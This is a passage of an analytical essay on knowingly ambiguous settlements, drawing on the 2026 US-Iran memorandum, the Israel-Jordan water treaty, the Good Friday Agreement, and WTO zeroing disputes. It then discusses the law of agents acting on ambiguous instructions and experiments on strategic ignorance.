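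The worst dispute was over Article 5, on the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas passed before the war. Iran promised to "make arrangements using its best efforts for the safe passage" of commercial ships, with "no charge for 60 days only". According to Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), a Reuters report, Iran took this as American recognition of its right to manage the whole strait. The United States and the Gulf states thought it meant only that Iran should help ships pass and not use force to restrict them.

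"Best efforts" is vague, but the two readings of "make arrangements" are incompatible. Libman, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, calls Iran's reading far-fetched, because a duty to clear one's own mines gives no right to control traffic, least of all in Omani waters. That is a good argument about the first half of the sentence, but Iran could find some support for its reading elsewhere in the text. A promise not to charge for "60 days only" suggests that charges might follow, and under the same article Iran is to discuss the strait's "future administration" with Oman.

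The article also requires the future arrangements to be "in line with applicable international law". Most states think that law guarantees transit passage, which a coastal state can't suspend. Iran says it has always objected to that rule and owes ships only innocent passage, a narrower right. Since this disagreement was well known before the war, both governments must have realised that they meant different rules by the same phrase. On Libman's account, the phrase still bars Iran from charging ships merely for passing, even under Iran's own theory.

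Evidence of what each side knew about "make arrangements" is less direct. *Why is Article 5 of MoU causing confrontations* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera report, notes that control of the strait had been a major sticking point in the talks. *US officials downplay text of the Iran agreement* (Treene and Liptak, 2026) reports that American officials considered the text extremely vague and partly meant to help Iran's leaders sell the deal at home. The officials said they were relying on private commitments that the text left out. Both sides therefore at least had reason to know that they might read the text differently.

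The clauses on Iran's frozen money were closer to those in the United Rentals merger. One article linked the release of the funds to progress in the talks on a final deal. Another said those talks could not begin until the parties were carrying out the first. Brett McGurk, an American who had negotiated with Iran before, pointed this out in *How to read the US-Iran draft agreement* (2026), a CNN analysis reprinted by Egypt Independent, and warned that it might cause a dispute. Within days, Vice President Vance said that the United States and Qatar would control the money and that Iran could spend it on American corn, soy and wheat. An Iranian ambassador replied that Iran alone would decide.

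In late June, the Revolutionary Guards warned ships to use only Iranian routes. Hours later, something hit a cargo ship in Omani waters. Libman attributes the attack to Iran, which had not claimed it by the time of the Al Jazeera report. The United States bombed Iranian targets in response. On 7 July it revoked the licence that let Iran sell oil, and President Trump then declared the agreement "over". He also proposed that the United States itself collect a 20 percent toll in the strait, which conflicted with his government's claim that passage was free. Neither side could impose its reading without open conflict, because the United States had the stronger military but Iran could threaten ships from its own coast.

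Iran's foreign ministry spokesman was still denying on 20 July that the memorandum contained any ambiguity, according to Express News' *امریکا کے ساتھ دستخط شدہ مفاہمتی یادداشت میں کوئی ابہام موجود نہیں* (2026), a report in Urdu. A government that wants to accuse the other side of a breach can hardly say that the text is unclear.

In early August, mediators tried to revive the deal with another 60 days of free passage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Mediators Seek to Revive US-Iran Deal, Open Hormuz for 60 Days* (2026). The original negotiating period ended without a final agreement, according to *Islamabad MoU* (2026) from Iran's state-run PressTV. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump rejects return to June MoU terms, Hormuz tensions escalate* cites sources who said Trump was no longer interested in the memorandum. By 19 September, Iran was accusing the United States of having prepared its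 withdrawal in advance, according to PressTV's *Iran* (2026).

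## Whether knowingly ambiguous settlements last

The American memorandum with Iran collapsed within weeks, whereas the United States and China have dealt with each other for more than four decades under a communiqué they read differently. Defenders of ambiguous settlements say they give the parties time to learn to trust each other, while the disputed point comes to matter less. Critics say they postpone the dispute, which returns when trust is lowest. This is plausible, because neither side wants to spoil good relations by raising the point, and they have little reason to hold back once relations are bad.

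Both claims could be true of the same clause at different times. Judging them requires knowing who eventually decided what the words meant and whether the parties could have agreed on clear ones.

### Water for Jordan

Israel and Jordan signed a peace treaty on 26 October 1994. Water was the last and most contentious issue, according to Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel preferred to list quantities because it feared that Jordan's claims would grow with its needs and extend to more of the Jordan River. The two countries settled on "rightful allocations", which sounds like rights but refers to amounts in an annex. Israel also refused to name the Sea of Galilee, although some of the water would clearly come from it. The annex places the source in the Jordan River "directly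 upstream from Deganya gates", and the negotiators deliberately left "Jordan River" ambiguous.

Some of the volumes are precise. Under the annex, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Water for the Future* (1999), Israel sends Jordan 20 million cubic metres each summer. In return, Israel pumps an extra 20 million in winter from the Yarmouk, a tributary. It also supplies 10 million a year until a desalination plant opens. Another clause requires the two countries to "cooperate in finding sources" for a further 50 million cubic metres a year of drinkable water for Jordan, but does not specify where the water will come from or who will pay for it.

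Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, concluded that negotiators deliberately included several ambiguities in the treaty between Israel and Jordan. Some left room to adjust water deliveries in a crisis without renegotiating, while others let each government present the treaty differently at home. Zeitoun, Abdallah and colleagues (2019), in *The Yarmouk Tributary to the Jordan River I*, cite his finding that Israel conceded 35 million cubic metres of water a year on the most extreme Israeli accounting and 245 million on the most extreme Jordanian one.

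The clause about extra water soon led to a dispute. In 1997, Prime Minister Netanyahu and King Hussein agreed that Israel would help bring Jordan about 48 million cubic metres more a year, half of it immediately and half after three years, once storage was ready (JTA's *Netanyahu, Hussein Resolve Dispute over Water Allocation* gives the figure in cubic feet). Haddadin (2014), who was Jordan's chief water negotiator and drafted the annex, writes in *The Jordan River Basin* that only the first half arrived.

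A severe drought followed. On 14 March 1999, five weeks after King Hussein's death, Israel told Jordan that it could not deliver the full amount of water that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Water Shortage Creates Tension for Israel, Arabs* reported that Israel wanted to halve the supply, while the Institute for Palestine Studies puts the proposed cut at 60 percent. Israel said that the two countries would share the deficit equally, according to MEES's *While Israel Reneges On Water Agreement With Jordan* (1999). JTA reported that Jordan's prime minister insisted on "full implementation" of the treaty, and that its parliament protested but rejected a motion to cancel it. By 23 April the governments had settled the matter without announcing any figures, according to JTA (1999).

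This dispute was less about wording than it appears. The Independent noted that the treaty had no provision for a region-wide shortage, so it was incomplete on this point. Nobody seems to have argued about "rightful allocations" or "Jordan River", the terms that the two sides had most clearly agreed to read differently. Jordan also had a good textual argument, since Article 6 requires both countries to fully respect the quantities in the annex.

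The dispute came at a bad moment, with a new king in Jordan and an election approaching in Israel, but its timing depended on rainfall, not on relations between the governments. They also resolved it in under six weeks. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, is more pessimistic. He found that when politics and water supplies are unstable, clarifying an agreement becomes much harder because the parties see more at stake than how to share water. He warns that past a certain threshold, a disagreement can turn into a conflict very quickly.

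In both 1997 and 1999, the parties themselves decided what Jordan would get. They probably could not have agreed on clear wording about rights or the lake, because each had rejected the other's. It is harder to judge whether they could have agreed on a rule for droughts. Such a rule would have been simple to draft using percentages of the river's flow, which Zeitoun and colleagues point out are easier for governments in dry regions to comply with than fixed volumes. But Israel had opposed joint management of the water partly because it might have had to bear the burden of droughts. The negotiators had evidently thought about drought, and they might well have failed to agree on who should get less water.

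People still disagree about whether Israel has kept its promises. INSS (2024), an Israeli research institute, says that Israel committed itself to 55 million cubic metres a year and has honoured this. Haddadin also says that both countries have honoured the annex despite cold relations, but he counts half of the additional 50 million as missing. Both accounts imply that Israel has supplied 55 million a year (20 + 10 + 25), but by Haddadin's count it owed 80 million (20 + 10 + 50). Israel has therefore supplied either everything it owed or about 69 percent of it, depending on how one reads the loose clause.

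The current dispute is about a different agreement, Israel's 2021 commitment to double the supply, which expired in 2025. Israel then made renewal depend on what Jordanian officials said about Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel conditions Jordan water supply on softened rhetoric, fueling new crisis*. Ben Ari (2026), in *Using water as political bargaining chip doesn't serve peace*, reports criticism that Israel is using water as leverage. By November, Jordan's shortages were getting worse, according to i24NEWS's *Jordan's water crisis deepens as Israel supply deal expires* (2026). A clear expiry date can evidently also reopen a question at a bad time.

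### Weapons in Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 set up a power-sharing government in Northern Ireland after thirty years of violence. Its signatories had to deal with decommissioning, the disposal of weapons held by paramilitary groups such as the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The parties to the talks, including Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, confirmed their intention to "use any influence they may have" to achieve decommissioning within two years of the referendums on the agreement.

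Unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, thought the Good Friday Agreement required the IRA to start disarming before Sinn Féin joined the government, or at least at the same time. Sinn Féin thought it had promised only to use its influence to bring about disarmament, and that its right to ministerial seats came from voters. Each side knew the other's view. On the day of the agreement, Prime Minister Tony Blair gave the unionist leader David Trimble a letter saying that in his view disarmament should begin straight away, but the letter did not bind Sinn Féin.

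The question did not fade:

- Ministers took office only in December 1999, and Britain suspended the new government ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm.
- The two years ran out in May 2000, before the IRA had given up any weapons.
- The IRA first put some weapons beyond use in October 2001. A year later, Britain suspended the government again after allegations of IRA spying.
- In September 2005 an independent commission reported that the IRA had disposed of its whole arsenal.

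Power-sharing returned in May 2007. *The State Department's Northern Ireland Special Envoys* argues that American diplomacy between 2001 and 2007 was pivotal in this.

Political pressure and outside events settled the dispute, rather than a tribunal ruling on which reading was right. The commission could check what happened to the weapons, but it had no power to rule on whether Sinn Féin could govern before the IRA disarmed. Keeping the weapons became politically harder for republicans after the attacks of September 2001, and harder still after a bank robbery and a murder in the winter of 2004–05 that many people blamed on IRA members. Each side got part of what it had read into the text, since Sinn Féin had ministers before the IRA gave up any weapons and the IRA eventually disarmed.

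The parties almost certainly could not have agreed on clear wording in April 1998. Sinn Féin was very unlikely to accept disarmament as a condition of office, and Trimble had trouble persuading his own party to accept even the ambiguous version. One of his negotiators, Jeffrey Donaldson, walked out of the talks on the last day.

The political scientist Noel Anderson, quoted in The Royal Gazette, says the ambiguity "carved out the time and space" for both sides to believe they could pursue their aims without violence. This is a better defence than saying the question went away, since the dispute over weapons repeatedly stopped the government from working but did not restart the war. The delay did political damage, though, and by 2003 Trimble's party had lost its lead to unionists who had opposed the agreement. Dingley (2005), in *Constructive Ambiguity and the Peace Process in Northern Ireland*,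 judges the whole agreement a surrender to terrorism that made sectarianism worse.

It is hard to say how much the wording contributed to the peace. *The Good Friday Agreement* (2019) warns that vivid first-hand accounts can lead people to give the negotiators too much credit, since wider social changes might have ended the conflict anyway.

The Sunningdale agreement of December 1973, an earlier settlement in Northern Ireland, provided for a Council of Ireland, which some nationalists saw as a step towards a united Ireland and many unionists feared for the same reason. The power-sharing government collapsed after five months. *Understanding aspiration, anxiety, assumption and ambiguity* calls the ambiguity of 1973–74 destructive and suggests that less ambiguity makes such hopes and fears easier to manage. But one can infer little from ambiguity alone, because Sunningdale differed from the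 1998 agreement in many other ways. In particular, the IRA was still fighting in 1973, and Sinn Féin took no part in the talks.

### Zeroing at the World Trade Organization

Neither Israel and Jordan nor the parties in Northern Ireland had a judge to interpret their agreements. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) did, but their argument continued after a ruling.

A company dumps goods when it exports them for less than their "normal value", usually the price at home. The importing country may then charge an extra duty based on the difference. *United States—Final Anti-Dumping Measures on Stainless Steel from Mexico*, a note on a 2008 case, describes zeroing as ignoring export sales above the normal value when calculating that difference. Suppose a product sells for $100 at home, and the exporter makes one sale abroad at $90 and another at $110. On average there is no dumping. With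 zeroing, the $110 sale cannot offset the $90 one, so the authorities find $10 of dumping on $200 of exports, a margin of 5 percent.

Governments negotiated the Anti-Dumping Agreement in the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994. The United States later said that negotiators had actively discussed restricting zeroing but that no such proposal had reached the draft texts, and concluded that it could continue zeroing. Its opponents relied on the duty to make a "fair comparison" between prices and, for one of the main methods, on a reference to "all comparable export transactions". Governments knew that they disagreed about zeroing, but whether each had a settled reading of these phrases in 1994 is less clear. This may therefore be closer to silence on a disputed point than to deliberate ambiguity.

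The negotiators also left it unclear how far WTO tribunals should defer to national authorities. Jean Monnet Program's *Trade Remedies* (2025) notes that anti-dumping disputes have a special standard of review. Under Article 17.6(ii), if a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", a tribunal must accept a national measure that rests on one of them. The United States saw this as a rule of deference. But the same article requires the tribunal to apply the customary rules of interpretation first, and these are essentially the rules of the Vienna Convention. Anyone who expects them to produce a single answer will think that tribunals hardly ever have to defer.

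The second ambiguity, over Article 17.6(ii), made the first, over zeroing, much more important. Under the American reading of the article, a country could go on zeroing as long as the agreement was unclear. The other reading required the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, to determine the agreement's correct meaning itself. The Appellate Body followed that reading in practice and repeatedly ruled against zeroing, beginning with a case that India won against the European Communities in 2001.

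Prusa and Vermulst (2011) discuss the eighth ruling on zeroing, from February 2009. They report that consultations had failed in every zeroing dispute, and that the lower panel was still ambivalent about whether the practice was unlawful. One member of the Appellate Body wrote separately in that case that both sides had substantive arguments but that the debate had to end. The parties still went on to argue about compliance. *US Compliance with WTO Rulings on Zeroing in Antidumping* (Hoekman and Wauters, 2011) examines disputes over how the United States had carried out the rulings, or failed to.

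The United States later blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which in December 2019 fell below the three members it needed to hear a new appeal. American officials cited zeroing as a leading example of judges adding obligations that governments had never accepted. Their other complaints included missed deadlines and the weight given to earlier rulings, so zeroing was only part of the reason for blocking appointments.

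A tribunal decided what the words meant, as Posner would want, but the United States lost and then disabled the tribunal by blocking appointments to it. Posner's argument against letting a party cancel a bet it has lost works for Colfax because the company cannot block the appointment of federal judges. Unions and employers who leave wording to an arbitrator also win some cases and lose others, whereas the United States kept losing on zeroing.

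Negotiators probably could not have obtained an explicit ban on zeroing in 1994, since the United States and the European Communities both used it. Exporting countries would presumably have resisted a rule explicitly permitting it. But the Uruguay Round covered many subjects, so governments might have accepted a clear rule on zeroing in exchange for a concession elsewhere. The case for ambiguity is therefore weaker here than in Northern Ireland, where the disputed point was more central to the settlement.

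### Firm and flexible wording compared

Three cases cannot show how settlements would have fared with different wording. A better test needs many terms and some reason to think that the firmly worded ones were not just the easy ones. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found an unusual opportunity for such a test in the Paris Principles, non-binding guidelines from 1991 for national human rights institutions. These institutions are independent agencies that monitor and promote human rights.

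Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days, and few of them expected to produce a text. A working group of four wrote one privately, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993. Governments therefore had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards institutions in 107 countries had when they were founded. The Principles recommend eight of these safeguards firmly, such as the power to start an investigation. They recommend nine in flexible language (vague, optional or conditional), such as the power to compel evidence. They omit the other five, such as protection from dismissal without cause. Institutions that existed before the meeting had on average 63 percent of the safeguards that later got firm wording and 64 percent of those that got flexible wording.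 Experts also rated the two groups almost equally hard to implement, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale.

For institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated chance of including a safeguard was:

| Countries | Safeguard not mentioned | Safeguard firmly recommended |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 74% |
| Democracies | 60% | 73% |
| Authoritarian states | 42% | 81% |

Flexible recommendations had no detectable effect compared with leaving a safeguard out, and may even have done harm. In authoritarian states, an institution founded before the meeting had a 64 percent chance of having a flexibly recommended safeguard, compared with 44 percent for one founded afterwards. Linos and Pegram suggest that these governments concentrated on the firmly recommended safeguards, where critics could easily spot a failure, and cut back on the rest. They treat the before-and-after comparison as more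 tentative because the two groups of institutions are in different countries.

Another reason for caution is that the people in Paris knew much more about human rights commissions than about the ombudsman, a single official who investigates complaints, so features typical of ombudsmen more often got flexible wording or none. If new institutions copied the commission model for other reasons, the firmly recommended features would have spread whatever the wording. Linos and Pegram control for how common each feature was before 1991, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

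The study also concerns vague and optional terms rather than terms with two rival meanings, and it measures how governments designed their institutions, not whether a settlement survived. Even so, its findings should discourage negotiators who hope that a soft commitment will gradually harden. A government that can choose how to read a commitment will often choose the less demanding reading. An ambiguous clause may still be worth having if it saves the rest of the agreement, but negotiators should not count on the clause itself to achieve much.

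### The selection problem

Negotiators use ambiguous words mostly for issues on which they can't agree, and those issues are likely to cause trouble however they are worded. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War arms control, makes the related argument that states create weak institutions when they are under pressure to create an institution but still disagree about whether it is a good idea. If such an institution achieves little, the cause may be the disagreement rather than the design.

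Comparing the failure rates of ambiguous and clear settlements can be misleading if negotiators use ambiguity more often in hard disputes. Suppose that, whatever the wording, 10 percent of 100 easy disputes and 50 percent of 100 hard ones resume after a settlement. Negotiators use ambiguous terms in 10 of the easy settlements and 80 of the hard ones. Of the 90 ambiguous settlements, 41 fail (46 percent), compared with 19 of the 110 clear ones (17 percent). Someone looking only at these rates would conclude that ambiguity more than doubles the risk, although it has no effect.

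Other kinds of selection can make ambiguity look better or worse than it is. Talks that collapsed because nobody could find an ambiguous formula leave no settlement to study, so comparing signed texts misses what may be the main benefit of ambiguity, which is making a settlement possible. Researchers also hear more about ambiguous clauses that cause a crisis than about those that never matter, and people tend to call an ambiguity "constructive" only after it has worked.

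A fair comparison of clear and ambiguous clauses would need issues that were equally hard before anyone chose the wording. Researchers could use drafts and minutes to score how strongly the parties disagreed about each clause, then compare clauses with similar scores that ended up clear or ambiguous for an unrelated reason, such as a deadline or a translator's mistake. Linos and Pegram did something close to this. For peace agreements, researchers could compare talks in which the parties narrowly accepted an ambiguous formula with talks in which they narrowly rejected one, counting failed talks as well as signed texts.

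Water treaties offer another way to test this, because droughts occur whether or not the governments trust each other. Researchers could compare how much more often neighbours quarrel in dry years than in normal years under treaties with and without a clear rule for shortages. But countries that expected to fight about droughts may have been the ones that couldn't agree on a rule, so researchers would still need to know how the negotiations went to judge the effect of the wording.

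## Agents whose principals keep their instructions ambiguous

Two governments can leave a clause in dispute for decades if nothing forces them to act on it, but someone who receives an ambiguous instruction usually has to act within days. Suppose the film's owner hires a sales agent, which makes her his principal, the person on whose behalf he acts. She writes to him, "Sell the remaining rights." He knows about her disagreement with the broadcaster. If he sells the streaming rights to an online platform, the broadcaster may say it already has them. If he leaves them out, the owner may lose a good sale.

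The owner and the broadcaster each wanted their own reading of "television" to prevail. The agent has no such stake in the meaning of "remaining rights". His job is to do what the owner wants, so once he learns what she means, it no longer matters how he would have read her words. She also chose those words alone, which makes it harder for her to blame him for them. And he can usually ask her what she means, and she should tell him unless she has a reason not to. When the broadcaster asks what she means by "television", they argue, because her answer could cost it money.

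A court can rule that two contracting parties never agreed. Such a ruling does little to resolve a dispute over an ambiguous instruction, because by the time anyone goes to court, the agent has either sold the rights or lost the chance to sell them, and someone has to bear the loss.

### Five reasons for leaving an instruction ambiguous

The owner may have written the four words carelessly, in which case asking one question solves the problem. Or the owner may have made them ambiguous on purpose, for quite different reasons.

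The principal may keep her instructions ambiguous because she wants to give the agent discretion. He knows the market better than she does, and she is happy for him to judge whether a streaming sale is worth a quarrel with the broadcaster.

She may not have decided whether to challenge the broadcaster, and "remaining rights" lets the agent start work on the uncontroversial sales.

Instructions may be ambiguous because several principals agreed only on the words. If two producers own the film, and one wants to sell streaming rights while the other wants to avoid a lawsuit, "remaining rights" may be the only wording both would sign. Envoys are in the same position when diplomats draft their instructions on behalf of states that disagree.

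The principal may want deniability, so that she can later say she never asked for what the agent did. She hopes he will sell the streaming rights, and if the broadcaster complains, she will say he misunderstood her. *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders*, the 1975 report of a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, describes how officials used euphemisms to discuss killing foreign leaders, partly to protect the president. The committee could not establish with certainty who had authorised what.

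Finally, she may intend the ambiguity for a third party. She and the agent have agreed privately that streaming is not for sale yet, but she wants the broadcaster to see the letter, worry about a rival and make an offer.

The agent can learn a good deal by asking whether he should sell the streaming rights:

| Why the owner was unclear | Her likely reply | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| To grant discretion | Either choice is fine | She gives him a goal or a minimum price, and has stood by his choices before |
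| She is undecided | Not yet, or what would they fetch? | She asks for options and puts off related decisions |
| Co-owners agreed only on the words | Each gives a different answer, or both repeat the wording | An earlier draft was clearer |
| To keep deniability | She doesn't need to know the details | She is exact about the result but not the method, and moves from email to telephone |
| To influence a third party | A clear answer in private | She copied the letter to the broadcaster |

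None of these signs is conclusive. Busy people ignore emails and prefer the telephone, and a principal who wants deniability will often talk as if she were granting discretion. The agent can probably best tell whether she wants deniability or is granting discretion by asking her to confirm in writing that he may sell streaming if he thinks it wise. A principal who is really granting discretion loses nothing by confirming it.

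### What the agent could reasonably understand

American law starts from the agent's point of view. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) quotes, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wishes him to act as he does. Section 2.02, in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), explains how he should interpret her:

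1. If he knows what she means, he must follow that meaning.
2. If he doesn't know, he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would. He has to consider the context, any circumstances he has notice of, and his fiduciary duty, which requires him to put her interests before his own.

The fiduciary duty matters here because a sales agent normally earns a commission. It forbids him to choose the wider reading of "remaining rights" for the sake of a larger commission.

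Courts look at what the agent understood when he decided how to act, whereas for a contract they look at what the parties knew when they made it. So if the owner emails the agent about streaming a week after her instruction, he has to take the email into account in any sale he hasn't yet made.

An agent who meets this test has done what he was hired to do, so the owner bears the loss. The sale to the platform binds her, and she has to deal with the broadcaster. If his reading was unreasonable, she can generally recover her loss from him, but the platform may still be able to hold her to the sale if she made him appear to have authority. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a 1921 Ceylon case that LawNet reprints, the chief justice asked whether a reasonable businessman would have felt justified in accepting the agent's assurance that he had authority. Staying hidden doesn't protect the owner either,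 because under section 2.06, which Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces, a principal whose existence the buyer didn't know about can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than a buyer would reasonably expect.

### Four hundred tons of sugar

English law reached a similar result in *Ireland v. Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in 1872. Livingston, a merchant in England, had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, at a price limit that covered cost, freight and insurance. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. They sent 400 tons, and he refused it. Although 400 tons was well below 450, the House of Lords thought the order could fairly be read to allow a smaller cargo, so Livingston bore the loss. Lord Chelmsford explained that a principal who gives an order with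 two possible meanings can't disown what the agent honestly did under one of them by saying that he meant the other.

The second meaning has to be a fair one, though. In *Boden v. French* (1851), a principal told his agent to sell at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. The agent sold at 15 shillings and sixpence with two months' credit, and the court held that the instruction could cover this, since the extra sixpence might make up for the delay. In *Bertram v. Godfray* (1830), an agent had undertaken to sell stock when the price was "at 85 or over". He had to sell when it reached 85 and could not wait for more. An agent who does wait bears the loss if the price falls.

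English courts have also traditionally read powers of attorney, which grant authority by formal deed, more strictly than letters or conversations. In one case, the court held that a power to sell and transfer securities did not include a power to pledge them for a loan. If the film's owner had appointed her agent by deed, a court would be more likely to decide that unclear wording did not give him authority over streaming.

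*Majeed v. Weiss* shows that a few ambiguous words can be enough for the rule to apply. Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, telegraphed his agent in the East, Gordon Bonas, asking him to get a seller to renew an expired offer. Bonas thought he was also meant to accept the offer once it was renewed, and he accepted it. According to the headnote in LawNet, Weiss was bound, and both the seller and Bonas could hold him to the contract.

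### When the agent should have asked

The Court of Appeal limited this protection in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore, then heard that the ship and cargo were lost. They got an Indian court to stop their bank from paying under its letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. By then another bank had paid the sellers and wanted its money back. The two banks disagreed about whether the credit had allowed that payment.

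Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted the rule from the sugar case but said that anyone relying on it must have acted reasonably. If an ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document, an agent may well have to ask his principal to clear it up before acting, if there is time, especially now that communication is so easy. An agent who chooses to guess when he could have asked therefore bears the loss if he is wrong.

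These remarks did not decide the case. According to the published summary of *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank*, the bank that issued the credit had clearly told the other bank that it could act under the credit and would be paid. The court gave judgment against the issuing bank without a full trial.

In Livingston's day, sending a question from Mauritius to England and getting an answer would have taken weeks. An agent can now ask in a minute, so Goff's exception may cover most ambiguities that an agent notices. The older rule still protects an agent who reasonably missed the other meaning, as Bonas perhaps did, or who had to act at once. It probably doesn't protect the film's sales agent, who knows about the streaming dispute and can phone the principal.

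Banks have tried to prevent ambiguous instructions. According to *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*, a journal note on a later case, the standard banking rules of 1993 required instructions for issuing a credit to be "complete and precise".

An agent's duty to ask what an instruction means doesn't require it to ask whether the instruction is wise. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She gave the instructions in person and confirmed them when the bank telephoned. The court held that a bank, which acts as its customer's agent when it makes payments, must carry out a clear and authorised instruction promptly. But it must make inquiries if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone acting for the customer is trying to defraud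 her, because she may not have authorised the payment.

### Do these rules suit a principal who is unclear on purpose?

The law on ambiguous instructions rests mostly on the assumption that the principal had one meaning in mind and expressed it badly. It still works well enough when a principal is granting discretion, since she has authorised both readings and should bear the loss if the agent chooses between them honestly and carefully.

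It works less well if the owner is undecided, because she has no meaning for the agent to discover. If he picks a reasonable one, he may commit her before she has decided. He should take steps she can reverse, such as finding out what platforms would pay, but not sign the contract. If he signs without asking her, it seems fair that he bears the loss.

With two co-owners, the agent can know what each of them means and still not know what "the principal" means, so he has to ask them together. If he relies on a private clarification from the producer who wants to sell streaming rights, he has helped one principal against the other, and he shouldn't be able to leave the other producer with the resulting loss. If both refuse to clarify, they should share the cost of any sensible action he takes, because they chose the wording to avoid settling the question between themselves.

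Ambiguity aimed at a third party causes the least trouble between principal and agent, since the owner can privately tell the agent what she means. Section 2.02 then binds the agent to that meaning, regardless of the letter's wording. But if the letter misleads a platform into buying the streaming rights from a disobedient agent, the owner may have to honour the sale and try to recover her loss from the agent.

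Deniability is the hardest case. In theory the owner gains very little from it, because if the agent knows what she means, that is her meaning even if she only hinted at it. She also has to keep up the denial afterwards. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a contract document could be read as letting agents make provisional sales that would bind the principals unless they objected. The court held that if the buyers had relied on this reading, and the principals did not object within a reasonable time, a jury could treat the principals' silence as assent. Weiss had repudiated one of his agent's purchases, but then dealt with some of the goods and accounted for them to the seller at the contract price. The court held that he had ratified the contract. Similarly, the film's owner can't repudiate the streaming sale and keep the money from it.

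Keeping the agent ignorant may not protect the principal either. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He found no problem. The US Supreme Court still treated the company as knowing about the rival's patent, because the company had believed that one probably existed and had deliberately avoided finding out.

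Deniability changes the evidence. Suppose selling the streaming rights now would earn the owner $400,000 more than waiting, but carries a 30 percent chance that she has to pay the broadcaster $2 million. The expected cost is $600,000, so she shouldn't sell. If a vague instruction gives her an even chance of shifting the damages to her agent, her own expected cost falls to $300,000, and selling looks $100,000 better than waiting. An agent who understood this would want at least $300,000 extra to take the job, which is more than the $100,000 she gains. Deniability therefore benefits her only if the agent underestimates the risk, can't afford to refuse, or has too little money to pay the damages, in which case the broadcaster goes uncompensated.

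Goff's duty to ask can make this worse, because the owner can say that her agent should have asked. It would be better to make her bear the loss if he asked and she avoided answering. The Scottish Court of Session's decision in *Garriock v. Walker* (1873) supports this. Storms had held up a ship carrying whale blubber from Shetland to Peterhead, and the cargo began to rot and turn to oil. Walker, who owned it, supplied some casks but repeatedly declined to take any responsibility for what the shipowners did. They took expert advice, had the blubber cleaned and put into casks, and delivered most of it. The court ordered Walker to pay the £50 freight, £113 in expenses and £50 for the delay.

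The case concerned a contract of carriage, not an ambiguous instruction, and the decision about the blubber could not be delayed, whereas a sale of streaming rights usually can be. If the owner doesn't reply, the agent should normally leave the rights unsold, and she can't complain that he missed a sale. She should bear the loss from a sale he did make only if waiting would also have been costly, or if she had given him good reason to think she wanted the sale. This rule also stops an agent from sending the owner a confusing question and treating her silence as permission.

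None of this should protect the agent from the broadcaster. If he knows that a sale will wrong someone else, a hint from his principal is no excuse. Agents are generally liable for their own wrongful acts, even when the principal is liable too.

### Experiments on avoiding knowledge

People seem to behave more selfishly when they can avoid knowing what their choices do to others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one participant choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and option B gave each of them $5. Of 19 choosers, 14 (74 percent) took the fair option.

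In another version, the choosers still knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but 14 of 32 did not. Among the 16 choosers for whom the stranger's payments were the same as before, only 6 (38 percent) took the fair option.

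The researchers also tested deniability directly by letting a computer cut in at a random moment and choose for a participant who had not yet decided. The stranger could not tell whether the participant or the computer had chosen. About a quarter of the choosers let the computer cut in, and roughly half of the rest took the selfish option.

These groups were small, but later work confirms the main finding. *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), combined experiments with 6,531 participants. It found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone was informed, which is less than half the drop in the original experiment.

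Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that the default strongly affected how many participants avoided learning the stranger's payments. When participants had to click to learn them, 45 percent stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25 percent stayed ignorant, and when they had to click to stay ignorant, only 3 percent did. An agent that asks a direct question may have a similar effect, because the owner can no longer stay vague by doing nothing. However, refusing to answer an agent is easier to excuse than clicking a button marked for staying ignorant.

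In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), some participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient over repeated rounds. Others hired an agent to divide it for them and could switch agents between rounds. Agents earned more when more principals hired them. Across three experiments, recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal didn't have to tell an agent to be selfish, because she could stop hiring the ones who shared. The film owner's choice of which agents to rehire might therefore reveal more about what she wants than her letters do.

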